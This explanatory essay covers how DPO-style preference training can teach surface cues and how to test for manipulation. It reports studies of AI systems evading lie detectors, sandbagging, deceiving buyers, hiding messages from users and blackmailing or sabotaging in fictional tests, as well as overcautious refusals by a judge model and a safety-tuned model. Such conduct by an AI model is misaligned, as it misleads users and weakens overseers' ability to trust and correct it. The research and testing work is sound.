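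There is little evidence on stability, because no study has compared DPO with a whole-conversation penalty on the same manipulation task. RL explores more than DPO, which let it evade Cundy and Gleave's weaker lie detectors. With a sound reward, the same exploration can help a model discover honest arguments. Wei and colleagues report only one penalty weight, 0.3, and tested each finished model five times, which does not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

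Both approaches depend on a judge, but whole-conversation training usually also needs a believable listener. The Old Bailey experiments used one Qwen model as juror, judge and final auditor, so a prosecutor that learned to manipulate in ways the model didn't detect would have appeared to improve. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judge's decisions on 30 games, but they saw its verdicts first, which may have made them more likely to agree.

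Replacing the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave similar results. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained against one simulated listener also became more persuasive with two others. These tests make it less likely that the models merely learned one listener's quirks, but language models may share weaknesses that people do not have.

A developer can also inspect preference pairs before training begins, as Lai and colleagues' expert did with the therapy pairs. With RL, the model generates the conversations during training, so reviewers can only sample them as they appear.

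## Why preference training learns surface cues, and how to weaken them

A model can learn a surface cue even when the labels are correct, as the garage pairs confounded by length and tone showed. Suppose the chosen response is always fairer and usually also calmer. Calmness then correlates with the label, although a calm answer can be as dishonest as an excited one. A model that learns to prefer calmness will rank similar pairs well but fail when a seller asks for lies in a calm tone.

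*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, DPO learns surface cues even with unlimited, correctly labelled preference pairs.

### How a cue gains weight

In the simplified setting, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Some features make the response better or worse. The rest are cues, and Moya and colleagues assume in their proof that changing only a cue would not change anyone's preference. Training can adjust the weights but not the features. They also assume that training adjusts the weights only slightly, so that DPO margins stay well below 1.

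A cue can then gain weight if it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, as calm does in the garage pairs. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to that feature's average difference, so the model starts to favour calm immediately. A cue can also gain weight if it varies with the size of the real difference, even when it averages zero over the whole dataset.

More pairs of the same kind do not help, because they bring the model closer to the weights that best fit the data, and those weights include the cue. This does no harm while calm answers are still the fair ones. When they no longer are, the model makes errors, and the size of these errors depends on how much weight the cue has and how far its relation to quality has shifted.

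### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. For small margins, the weights that DPO learns are

weights = (2/β) × M⁻¹ × μ

where μ lists the average difference in each feature, chosen minus rejected, and M is a table (a matrix) of the average products of those differences. Multiplying by its inverse, M⁻¹, allows for the overlap between features.

Suppose the chosen response is fairer than the rejected one by 0.5 in half the pairs and by 1.5 in the other half. Suppose it is also calmer by 1 in 90% of pairs and less calm by 1 in the other 10%, regardless of the difference in fairness. The differences then average 1 for fairness and 0.8 for calm, their squares average 1.25 and 1, and their product averages 0.8. Without the factor 2/β, which scales both weights equally, the formula gives weights of 0.59 for fairness and 0.33 for calm.

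Now the model compares a calm, manipulative answer with a fair, emotive one that is 0.4 higher on fairness. Fairness adds 0.4 × 0.59 = 0.24 to the fair answer's score, but calmness adds 0.33 to the manipulative answer's score. The model therefore scores the manipulative answer higher, although no label in its training data favoured manipulation. The fair answer would need a fairness advantage of at least 0.56 to score higher.

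Calm gets this weight because the formula sets the weights to bring every pair's score difference as close as possible to the same target, 1 in these units. Fairness alone would get a weight of 0.8, giving a difference of only 0.4 in the closer pairs. Adding some weight for calm brings most of those pairs nearer to 1.

The second way of gaining weight can make a cue's weight negative. Suppose the chosen response is calmer by 1 when it is fairer by 1.5, and less calm by 1 when it is fairer by 0.5. The difference in calm now averages zero, but the weights come out as 1 for fairness and −0.5 for calm. The model penalises calm because doing so makes all the score differences equal.

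### How far the result extends

The formula is only a rough guide for this example, since some of the margins would exceed 2. With the exact DPO loss and very long training, the weight on fairness would keep growing while the weight on calm levelled off, so the fair answer would eventually win. With noisy labels, the exact loss can give the cue no weight at all. This happens when the chance of each verdict follows the Bradley–Terry formula and depends only on the real difference, the data is unlimited, and the model can represent the real difference. The labels in the example do not follow that pattern, because they favour the better response every time.

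Moya and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the assumptions fail. They trained a small neural network on artificial features, scrambled so that the network could not read the real features and the cues separately. They then reversed the cues, so that the better option in each test pair had the worse cue. The network ranked about 25% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

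The published settings make this a severe test because one of the cues tracked quality with much less noise than the real features did, so relying on it was the best way to predict the labels. The experiment shows that extra data does not stop a network from relying on such an accurate cue, but weaker cues may not all do similar damage.

### A cue that no single pair shows

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cue that, unlike the calm cue, people can't see by reading the pairs. The paper studies OLMo 3. About half of that model's preference data consists of the size-based pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

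Blank and colleagues asked models factual multiple-choice questions and objected to their correct answers. The score is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 objections of varying force. OLMo 3's score rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. That rise is much larger than the one Yang and colleagues measured on a similar test, but Blank and colleagues used only questions that every model in their study had answered correctly.

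The increase came mainly from the Qwen pairs. The model gave in 35% of the time when trained on these pairs alone, but only 0.6% of the time when their labels were reversed. Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the trained model seems to have picked up this difference between the two models that wrote the responses.

Yet the pairs contained no examples of giving in. Only 4% of the conversations in the dataset had more than one turn. A search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, and in all of them the user asked for a reasonable update and both responses made it. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy made little difference, so the signal was probably spread thinly over the whole dataset.

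The researchers then trained 15 models on pairs from different authors. The log ratio of the two authors' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic but also differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that sycophancy itself passed from author to student. The effect recurred in Tülu 3. Its original pairs, which came from many authors, had slightly lowered its sycophancy, but pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

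KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO all raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses raised it less than half as much as DPO did, presumably because imitation does not exaggerate the difference between two authors.

A trainer could run into the same problem when trying to reduce manipulation. If the chosen responses come from a generally more flattering writer than the rejected ones, a model might learn flattery even from pairs that are all about garage measurements. Reading the pairs would not reveal this, but testing both writers for flattery beforehand might.

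### Why DPO is sensitive to wording

DPO's implicit reward is particularly prone to relying on wording as a cue. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with an ordinary reward model, which calculates a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. Both used the same starting models, data and loss.

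In a controlled experiment, researchers used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses expressing agreement and four rejected ones expressing disagreement. The ordinary reward model and the implicit reward both learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the ordinary reward model still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

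That result is far worse than guessing, and it happens because possible next words compete for probability. If training makes "won't fit" more likely, other honest words that could have come at the same point, such as "is too long", may become less likely. Similarly, lowering the probability of one phrase for false urgency can raise the probability of another. An ordinary reward model avoids this competition because it does not divide probability among words. It also tends to represent paraphrases similarly.

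The gap is smaller with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large set of general-purpose preference pairs, and measured how often each kind of reward ranked new pairs correctly.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75% | 65% |
| Same kind, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
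| Mathematics and programming | 62% | 72% |

The implicit reward did better on unfamiliar subjects, but its weakness with paraphrases matters for manipulation because a persuader can apply the same pressure in many different words. These tests measured only how the rewards ranked existing responses, not what a DPO-trained model would write.

Switching to an ordinary reward model would not remove surface cues altogether, because Moya and colleagues show that their proof also covers the usual way of training one. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) describes reward models that give high scores for verbosity, an agreeable tone or sycophancy.

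### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in their cues. For example, two answers might both give the garage's length, mention the free street parking and suggest a visit on Saturday, but one is warm and the other is dry. The trainer randomly picks which one to label as chosen, or includes the pair twice with opposite labels. The DPO loss function stays the same.

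Labelling ties at random penalises any consistent preference between the two responses. If a tie appears with both labels and the model has a margin of 2 in favour of the dry answer, the loss is 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when it does not, an average of 1.13. With a margin of zero, the loss is 0.69 for both labels. The average loss is therefore lowest when dryness does not affect the margin, and once the margin reaches zero, the tie has no further net effect on training.

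Suppose a quarter of the training set in the worked example consists of ties between responses that are equally fair but differ in calm. The weight on fairness rises from 0.59 to 0.68, and the weight on calm falls from 0.33 to 0.19. The emotive answer that is fairer by 0.4 now gains 0.27 for fairness and loses only 0.19 for tone, so the model scores it higher. With a larger share of ties, the weight on fairness would approach 0.8, its value without the calm cue.

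The margin measures only change from the reference model, so a tie discourages training from adding a preference for the cue but does not remove an existing one. Models usually flatter already after SFT, and training them on ties between flattering and plain versions of the same answer would not reduce that. To reduce it, the trainer needs pairs in which the less flattering response is labelled as preferred.

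### Choosing hotels with misleading cues

Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. The model read descriptions of two hotels and recommended one. Price, distance, star rating and useful amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also contained irrelevant details, such as the size of the lobby and the number of employees, which correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs.

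The researchers compared ordinary DPO with two versions that added ties, which made up 30% of the training set. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. In the first version, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best possible irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In the second, the slightly better hotel had the better irrelevant details.

| Training data | Cues as in training | Cues unrelated to quality | Cues reversed |
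|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties, strong contrast in cues | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With ties, cues following quality | 91% | 82% | 77% |

Testing only on pairs like the training data would have shown no difference between the three models. When the cues were reversed, the model trained on ties with a strong contrast did much better than the one trained on the other ties. Both used the same amount of data, so extra training alone cannot explain the gain. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversed cues rose by 11.4 percentage points when the share of ties went from zero to 10%, and by another 10.9 points when it went from 10% to 50%.

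The hotel task is still very different from manipulation. The cues were in the prompt and the model only had to pick a hotel, whereas tone and flattery are features of text that the model writes. The researchers also knew exactly which details were irrelevant, because they had built the task that way.

### Choosing which ties to use

If the model is already indifferent between a warm and a dry answer, training on that tie changes nothing. In the follow-up paper *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on the ordinary pairs and then measure its margin on each candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction and train a new model, from the original starting point, on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

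They tried this on a version of the hotel task and on an emoji task. In the emoji task, the chosen response was always the safer of two answers to a prompt, and it usually contained more of a particular emoji. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer stripped of emojis. With 500 ties and the cues reversed at test time, choosing ties by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for choosing them at random. On the emoji task, it gave 68.4%, compared with 59.3%.

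They also tried a more elaborate rule that estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on cues. It did about as well as the simple margin on hotels and worse on emojis, and it required more computation. After one extra training run, selecting by margin requires only the probabilities of the candidate responses.

Selecting ties by margin could backfire in training against manipulation. A large margin on a supposed tie may mean that the model is relying on tone, or that one response is manipulative and the model has detected a difference the labeller missed. The rule would select both kinds of pair, and random labels on the second kind would weaken a distinction the model should keep. This problem hardly arose in the experiments, because the researchers made each tie by changing details known to be irrelevant. Trainers who collect ties from labellers would benefit from rechecking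 the ones with the largest margins.

### Reversing the labels on style-only pairs

A dataset may already contain ties that are wrongly labelled as preferences. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) wanted to help models recall recently learned facts. They used reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In one dataset, about two thirds of the model's own answers were correct and differed from the reference only in style, so ordinary DPO taught the model to avoid correct answers.

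Their method uses a judge model to find these pairs, reverses their labels, and gives each a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real difference. Suppose the rejected response is chattier than the chosen one in 300 garage pairs, but dishonest in only 100 of them. Then p is one third, and each of the 200 reversed pairs gets a weight of one half. The 100 ordinary pairs push the model away from chattiness, and the 200 reversed pairs push it back with half the weight per pair, so the two effects cancel at the start of training.

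On questions about a collection of stories, the best model trained this way scored 59.2%, against 56.2% before preference training and 56.5% for the best run with ordinary DPO. Correcting only for length gave 57.3%, which suggests that a cap on length differences, like the one in OLMo 3's data, would solve only part of the problem. On facts that change over time, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the new method raised it to 98.2%.

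The same approach could suit safety datasets that mark the model's own response as rejected whether or not anything is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues got their three worst results from datasets of this kind. But if a judge misses a subtle distraction and classes the pair as style-only, the method trains the model to prefer the distraction. Random labels would do less harm, because over many such pairs they would not push the model in either direction.

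The cancellation also holds only at the start of training, and it assumes that all pairs share the same difference in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara note that it does not address a cue's correlation with the real difference, so they limit the amount of training. In early runs, reversed labels also made the usual ending of the chosen responses less likely, and the model repeated itself up to the length limit. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end marker out of the calculation.

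### Pairs aimed at a named cue

A trainer who knows the cue can weaken it with pairs in which the better response has the tone usually found in rejected responses. In the garage dataset, the chosen response would be warm and fair and the rejected one calm and manipulative. Unlike a tie, such a pair also teaches the model something about fairness.

The small-margin formula lets us compare the remedies in the worked example. In each of the last three rows, the added pairs make up a quarter of the training set. The reversed ties have the same 90% lean towards calm that the ordinary pairs had before reversal, and the formula p/(1 − p) gives them a weight of 3.

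| Training data | Weight on fairness | Weight on calm | Extra fairness needed to overcome the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| With randomly labelled ties | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| With reversed ties | 1.08 | −0.43 | 0.40 |
| With aimed pairs | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In this example, aimed pairs do best, but they can overshoot. If their share exceeded about 44%, the chosen response would be the less calm one in most of the dataset, and the model would begin to favour emotive answers. Reversed ties overshoot at once if training continues until the weights settle, although their first training step is perfectly balanced. Randomly labelled ties reduce the weight on calm more slowly, but no share of them makes it negative.

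Ties also help when the trainer does not know the cue. Two equally honest answers by different authors may differ in length, rhythm, politeness and many features nobody has thought to measure, and a random label discourages the model from relying on any of them. Pairs aimed at calm leave the other cues in place. Ties that pair an answer from each of OLMo 3's two Qwen authors might therefore weaken the hidden sycophancy signal, though Blank and colleagues did not try this.

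No one has tested tie training, Selective Tie Learning or Style-Debiased DPO on manipulation. The closest experiment is the emoji task, which uses safe and unsafe responses. The evidence for minimal edits and the token weighting in TD-DPO is somewhat more direct, because Lai and colleagues used both against sycophancy in simulated therapy.

### When equally good responses are hard to find

Tied responses do not have to be exactly equal in quality. This matters because nobody can measure exactly how good a response is, and people disagree more about manipulation than about hotels. Moya and colleagues used near-ties in the hotel task, and their analysis requires only that the responses differ much less in quality than in their cues.

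The result of the worked example holds even if the ties are quite far from equal. Suppose one response in every supposed tie is actually fairer by 0.3, and is as likely to be the calm one as the emotive one. The weights become 0.65 for fairness and 0.21 for calm, instead of 0.68 and 0.19, and the model still scores the answer that is fairer by 0.4 higher. Asking labellers to pick the better response in such close pairs would be riskier, because if calm swayed even some of their decisions, the new labels would strengthen the cue.

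Moya and colleagues do not settle how to produce ties in large numbers, but they outline three approaches. If the trainer knows the cue, an editor can change it directly, for example by making an honest answer longer without adding facts. If the trainer suspects several cues, the editor can vary each in turn. If the cue is unknown, the trainer can build tie-like pairs from responses to different prompts, which differ in many features. Labellers can also supply ties by marking two responses as equally good, a judgement that many datasets do not use but that would be valuable here.

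Ties are safer when both responses are fair. Two equally manipulative responses also count as a tie, but one of them would be labelled as chosen, and ORPO, or DPO with an added SFT term, would train the model to imitate it.

Some cues cannot be separated from manipulation. The proof assumes that changing a cue leaves the quality of the response unchanged, which is reasonable for headings or emojis, and usually for length, but much less certain for urgency or fear. A seller's model could report last winter's car thefts in one plain sentence or in a frightening paragraph with the same facts, and the second version might be manipulative because of its tone. Training on that pair as a tie would teach the model that the extra fear does not matter. Warm and dry versions of an honest answer are a better first choice for tied pairs.

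## How to test whether the behaviour has changed

After adding ties or rewriting the pairs, a trainer still has to check whether the seller's model has stopped manipulating buyers or only sounds different. The table lists seven tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | With the seller's model | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | The honest answer gains on the manipulative one in every training pair | Training failed to separate the two responses |
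| Free generation | The model writes its own answers to new questions about garages | The model ranks answers well but still writes manipulative ones |
| Paraphrases | Buyers ask in other words, or request a short or cheerful answer | The change depends on the wording of the training prompts |
| Tactics left out of training | A model whose pairs contained no threats talks to a buyer who wants to pull out | The model avoids only the tactics in its training pairs |
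| New domains | The model sells insurance or gives advice on diet | The change applies only to houses |
| Long conversations | A buyer raises doubts over 20 messages | The model misleads gradually, through messages that look harmless one at a time |
| Real people | People talk to the model, make a decision and then learn the facts | Simulated buyers and judge models missed an effect on people |

The earlier tests are still necessary after a model passes a later one, because a model that is honest with long-winded buyers may lie when someone asks for a one-line answer.

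### Near-perfect training and no refusals

A model can pass the first test and fail the second completely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In the second attempt, the model generated both the refusals and the harmful answers for the preference pairs. After 153 training steps with β = 0.1, nearly every pair had a positive margin, and the average margin was 1.03. Yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests, and apparently none of the four training prompts that the researchers tried.

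The weak run in the garage example had almost the same margin, and the worse answer stayed more likely there too. Menezes and colleagues add a second explanation. During training, the algorithm scores each word of a response given the words before it. In use, the model chooses the first word itself, and that choice largely determines whether it refuses.

The refusals had an average implied reward of 0.85, so their log-probability had risen by about 8.5. Suppose the chance of opening with a refusal went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That accounts for 2.3 of the rise, and the other 6.2 comes from later words, which matter only after a refusal has begun. The whole refusal is now nearly 5,000 times more likely than before, but the model starts one in only 1 of every 1,000 answers.

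With only sixteen test requests, a model with a true refusal rate of almost a fifth could still refuse none of them. But the third attempt, which used about 28,400 pairs from other sources, did not make the model safe either. SFT on refusals mixed with helpful answers and general data did work. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, compared with 1% to 3% before this training. This is not a fair comparison of SFT and DPO, because the second DPO attempt used an earlier generation of the model and different data.

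A free-generation test should also check for overcorrection. One version of Manacá refused half of 34 acceptable requests, after the share of general data in its training mix had fallen to about 11%. The final version refused 9.2% of 184 such requests. To check for overcorrection in the seller's model, the test should include houses with long garages.

Judge models can distort these tests by refusing to score some responses. In a separate test of answer quality, Claude refused to score answers to two of the six safety questions, whichever model had written them. The published averages were therefore based on only four questions, which nobody had noticed. A judge might also refuse to grade threats or blackmail, so testers should report how many responses it skipped.

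### Changes in wording

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, on harmful requests. After SFT, the model refused almost all of them. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests, but it complied about 7.6% of the time when the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Users often add such instructions, but standard safety tests usually leave them out.

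A developer testing the seller's model should therefore ask for short answers, tables and cheerful answers as well as plain ones. The developer should also ask for lies told in a calm tone, because reversing the cues in the hotel experiment exposed differences between models that ordinary test pairs had not shown.

However, the prompt's technical format should stay the same. When Menezes and colleagues asked an intermediate version of Manacá about photosynthesis using another model family's format, the model described a photograph. A model this confused would not manipulate anyone, so a careless tester could wrongly conclude that it was honest.

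### Tactics missing from the training pairs

To test for a broader change, a trainer can leave one tactic, such as threats, out of the preference pairs and check for it after training. If threats become rarer too, the model has learned more than to avoid the specific tactics in the pairs. If they become more common, training may have replaced one kind of manipulation with another, as it did in Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

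A test for changes in manipulative behaviour needs a long list of tactics. *CogManip* covers 15 strategies in 1,000 scenarios, including emotional support, shopping and life planning. In each scenario, the tested model receives a hidden objective and talks to a simulated user for four turns. A judge model then scores every strategy from 0 to 10. *CogManip* tested 13 models this way, producing 13,000 conversations.

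Two of the bluntest strategies, denying facts and doubling down on a falsehood, never appeared. The most common were sycophantic feedback, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging (deliberately holding back), each with an average score above 3. The researchers suggest that safety training penalises blunt tactics heavily and leaves subtler ones in place. They tested only finished models, so they could not check what any stage of training had changed. Still, a test mostly for flat denials would have given all 13 models a perfect score.

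### Different tasks

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, asked whether the models that manipulate most in one task also do so in others. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings and varied three factors: whether the instructions forbid, permit or don't mention manipulation (framing), the reward or penalty attached to the model's behaviour (incentive), and how much the model needs manipulation to succeed (difficulty).

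| Setting | What the researchers measured | Strongest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | Difficulty |
| Village | Keeping tokens back from a common pool | Framing |
| Sales | False or misleading answers to a buyer's five questions | Difficulty |
| Committee | Rating a favoured candidate too highly | Difficulty |
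| Inbox | Hiding messages that the user should see | Framing, compared with difficulty |

They ranked the models in each setting by how much each manipulated when the instructions permitted it, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same in two settings, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed. The average correlation across the ten pairings of the first five settings was 0.055. The correlation between debate and sales was −0.54, and the most manipulative model in debate was the least manipulative in sales.

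With only six models, a single correlation of −0.54 could easily be due to chance, so the average is better evidence. The rankings might disagree even if each model had a stable tendency to mislead, because the debate score depends on how persuasive a model is and the village score depends on how selfish it is. Still, the result means that a developer cannot infer a model's honesty in sales from its debate score.

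A test needs to account for the factor that most affects how often the model lies. In the sales setting, false answers depended mainly on how bad the product was. Lying about a garage that is long enough would not help a seller's model, so the test needs houses with serious faults. In bargaining, the penalty for lying mattered more.

Zaman and colleagues propose that difficulty matters most when a model misstates facts, while framing and incentive matter most when it misrepresents what it will do or takes a manipulative action. They predicted in advance that the inbox would follow the second pattern, and it did for all six models. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after they allowed for the small number of settings (p = 0.106), so the rule is tentative.

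### Long conversations with simulated users

Testing single answers cannot detect the kind of manipulation in the laptop example, where no individual message looked deceptive. Tests of whole conversations usually simulate the other speaker, because holding thousands of conversations with people would be slow and expensive.

*CogManip* scores how well the simulated user keeps an independent judgement, from 0 (giving in completely) to 1 (full resistance). Averaged by model and type of scenario, this score had a correlation of −0.89 with the amount of manipulation. The correlation is weaker evidence that manipulation works than its size suggests, because GPT-4o played the user and a version of GPT-4o was also the judge. The judge also appears to have produced both scores from the same transcript. If so, rating a conversation as manipulative may have made it more likely to rate the user as giving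 way. The conversations last only four turns, which is too short to show much gradual pressure.

Simulated users can also affect the tested model's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated users than in those with real participants. They think this is because simulated users behave differently from real people.

### Effects on real people

The same researchers ran nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

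The researchers gave two versions of the model the same kind of hidden goal, but told one to use manipulative cues and the other not to deceive. They counted cues only in the policy studies, where 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% of the second version's.

Despite this difference, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes: stronger opinions, reversed opinions, willingness to act and giving money. Both outperformed the cards on the first three. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened more opinions but did not reverse more or attract more money. In health, it reversed more opinions.

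Among the cues, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other people and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A model might turn to guilt because a participant is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective.

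In *CogManip*, by contrast, emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly associated with simulated users giving in. The two studies define their tactics differently, but the difference in their results is a reason to check simulated results on people.

Suppose preference training cut the share of replies with manipulative cues from 30% to 9% in a model playing a house seller. On the process view this would be an improvement, but it would not show that fewer buyers are misled. A developer has to measure that separately, and has to check what buyers believe about the house as well as whether they changed their minds, since an honest argument can change minds too.

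Human studies have their own limits. For ethical reasons, the researchers used invented funds and supplements, and small sums of money. They also compared one model under two sets of instructions, rather than before and after training.

### Why one benchmark cannot certify a model

Results from tests on people vary with the setting as much as those from simulations do. Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, although the cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive in health. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

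A single benchmark can be misleading about how manipulative a model is. In the inbox setting, the Claude model that Zaman and colleagues tested hid almost nothing, even when the instructions permitted manipulation, while four of the other five models scored above 0.25. In debate, sales and committee work, the Claude model was in the middle of the group.

A perfect test score does not rule out rare manipulation. If a model manipulates in none of 1,000 test conversations, its true rate of manipulation could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million conversations. That calculation assumes the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which no benchmark can guarantee.

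### Training for the test

Training a model on cases similar to a test it failed can leave much of the misbehaviour in place. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Researchers at Anthropic generated similar dilemmas and used SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

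Misbehaviour fell much further, to about 3%, when the training responses also explained the ethics of the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers produced these responses by adding instructions to the prompts, which they deleted before training, as Butcher did. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The test had become less useful for finding problems, and the model was not much safer in general.

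The "difficult advice" data did transfer. In these chats, the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma, and the model gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of them matched the effect of 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

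In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later RL that rewarded harmlessness. In the Old Bailey experiments, the later RL rewarded persuasion, and the effect of clean examples wore off. Anthropic's result therefore does not show that the benefits would last through RL that rewards sales.

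None of these experiments used DPO, and the models and audits were Anthropic's own. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the methods work. A trainer could try the same idea with preference pairs. In one pair, for example, a seller might ask the model how to hurry a hesitant buyer, and the chosen response would suggest honest ways to do it and explain why inventing a rival buyer is wrong.

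Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. If the same is true of preference training, pairs that reduce manipulation in one model may not do so in another, so each new model needs its own tests.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Behavioural tests cover only the prompts tried. Looking inside the model may show whether the ability to produce unwanted text is gone or merely inactive. Early evidence comes from work on toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, an already old and small model. Its toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

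The researchers had identified components of the network that, when active, make insults and obscenities more likely. DPO left these components almost unchanged. It made tiny changes throughout the network, which together kept the model's internal activity away from the patterns that switch the components on. When the researchers made seven of the components ten times as sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model wrote as fluently as before.

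*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later corrected part of this account. It found that the lower activity of such components accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement, depending on the model, so most of the effect comes from elsewhere in the network. The correction does not affect Lee and colleagues' other finding, that a small intervention could bring the toxic behaviour back.

Toxicity is easier to locate than manipulation because it depends heavily on particular words. Training shouldn't remove all knowledge of manipulation, since a model needs to recognise false urgency to warn a buyer about it. But if training mostly suppresses a behaviour, later training could revive it, so developers should repeat their tests after every further stage of training.

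### Tracing behaviour to preference pairs

When a test reveals a problem, a developer can look for the training pairs that caused it. Xiao and Aranguri did this for the formatting loophole in OLMo 2. They collected 150 prompts on which the SFT version refused and the DPO version complied, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the refusals and the compliant responses. They then calculated the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,341 training pairs. They treated the pairs whose difference pointed most nearly in the same direction as that average as the likely causes.

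To check that these pairs really caused the behaviour, the researchers changed the data and repeated the DPO training from the SFT version.

| Change to the training data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top suspects | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 top suspects | 1.7% |

Swapping the labels lowered the model's mathematics score from 72.5% to 68.2%, but swapping random labels lowered it by about the same amount. Removing pairs caused no such drop.

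In the pairs ranked most suspect, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these pairs. They came from an automatic process in which GPT-4o graded responses from 20 models. The labels were inconsistent as well as sometimes harmful. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account of the study, describes one pair in which the chosen response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and another, from the opposite end of the ranking, in which the chosen response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

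Tracing may not work for every fault. In Blank and colleagues' study, removing suspect pairs did little to reduce OLMo 3's sycophancy. Xiao and Aranguri studied only one behaviour, which was not manipulation, in one model family.

Researchers have also searched for changes without knowing what to look for, by grouping ordinary prompts and training pairs that had similar differences in internal activity. They found longer greetings, bold headings and more compliance with harmful requests. A person still has to interpret each group, but the method could reveal a manipulative tactic that the tester hadn't listed.

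Reading a random sample of pairs is a poor substitute for such methods, because DPO ends up giving much of the weight to a small share of the pairs. An auditor who read a random 50 of the 1,000 pairs that Sasaki and Sato used would expect to see only five of the 100 most heavily weighted. Sasaki and Sato also proved that, in a simplified linear model of training, the direction of the update eventually depends only on the pairs that are hardest to separate.

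Those pairs are a good place to start reading, because the two responses in a pair may be hard to separate when the manipulation is subtle or the label is wrong. The weight measures only how strongly a pair affects the model, so the auditor still has to work out the direction of the effect.
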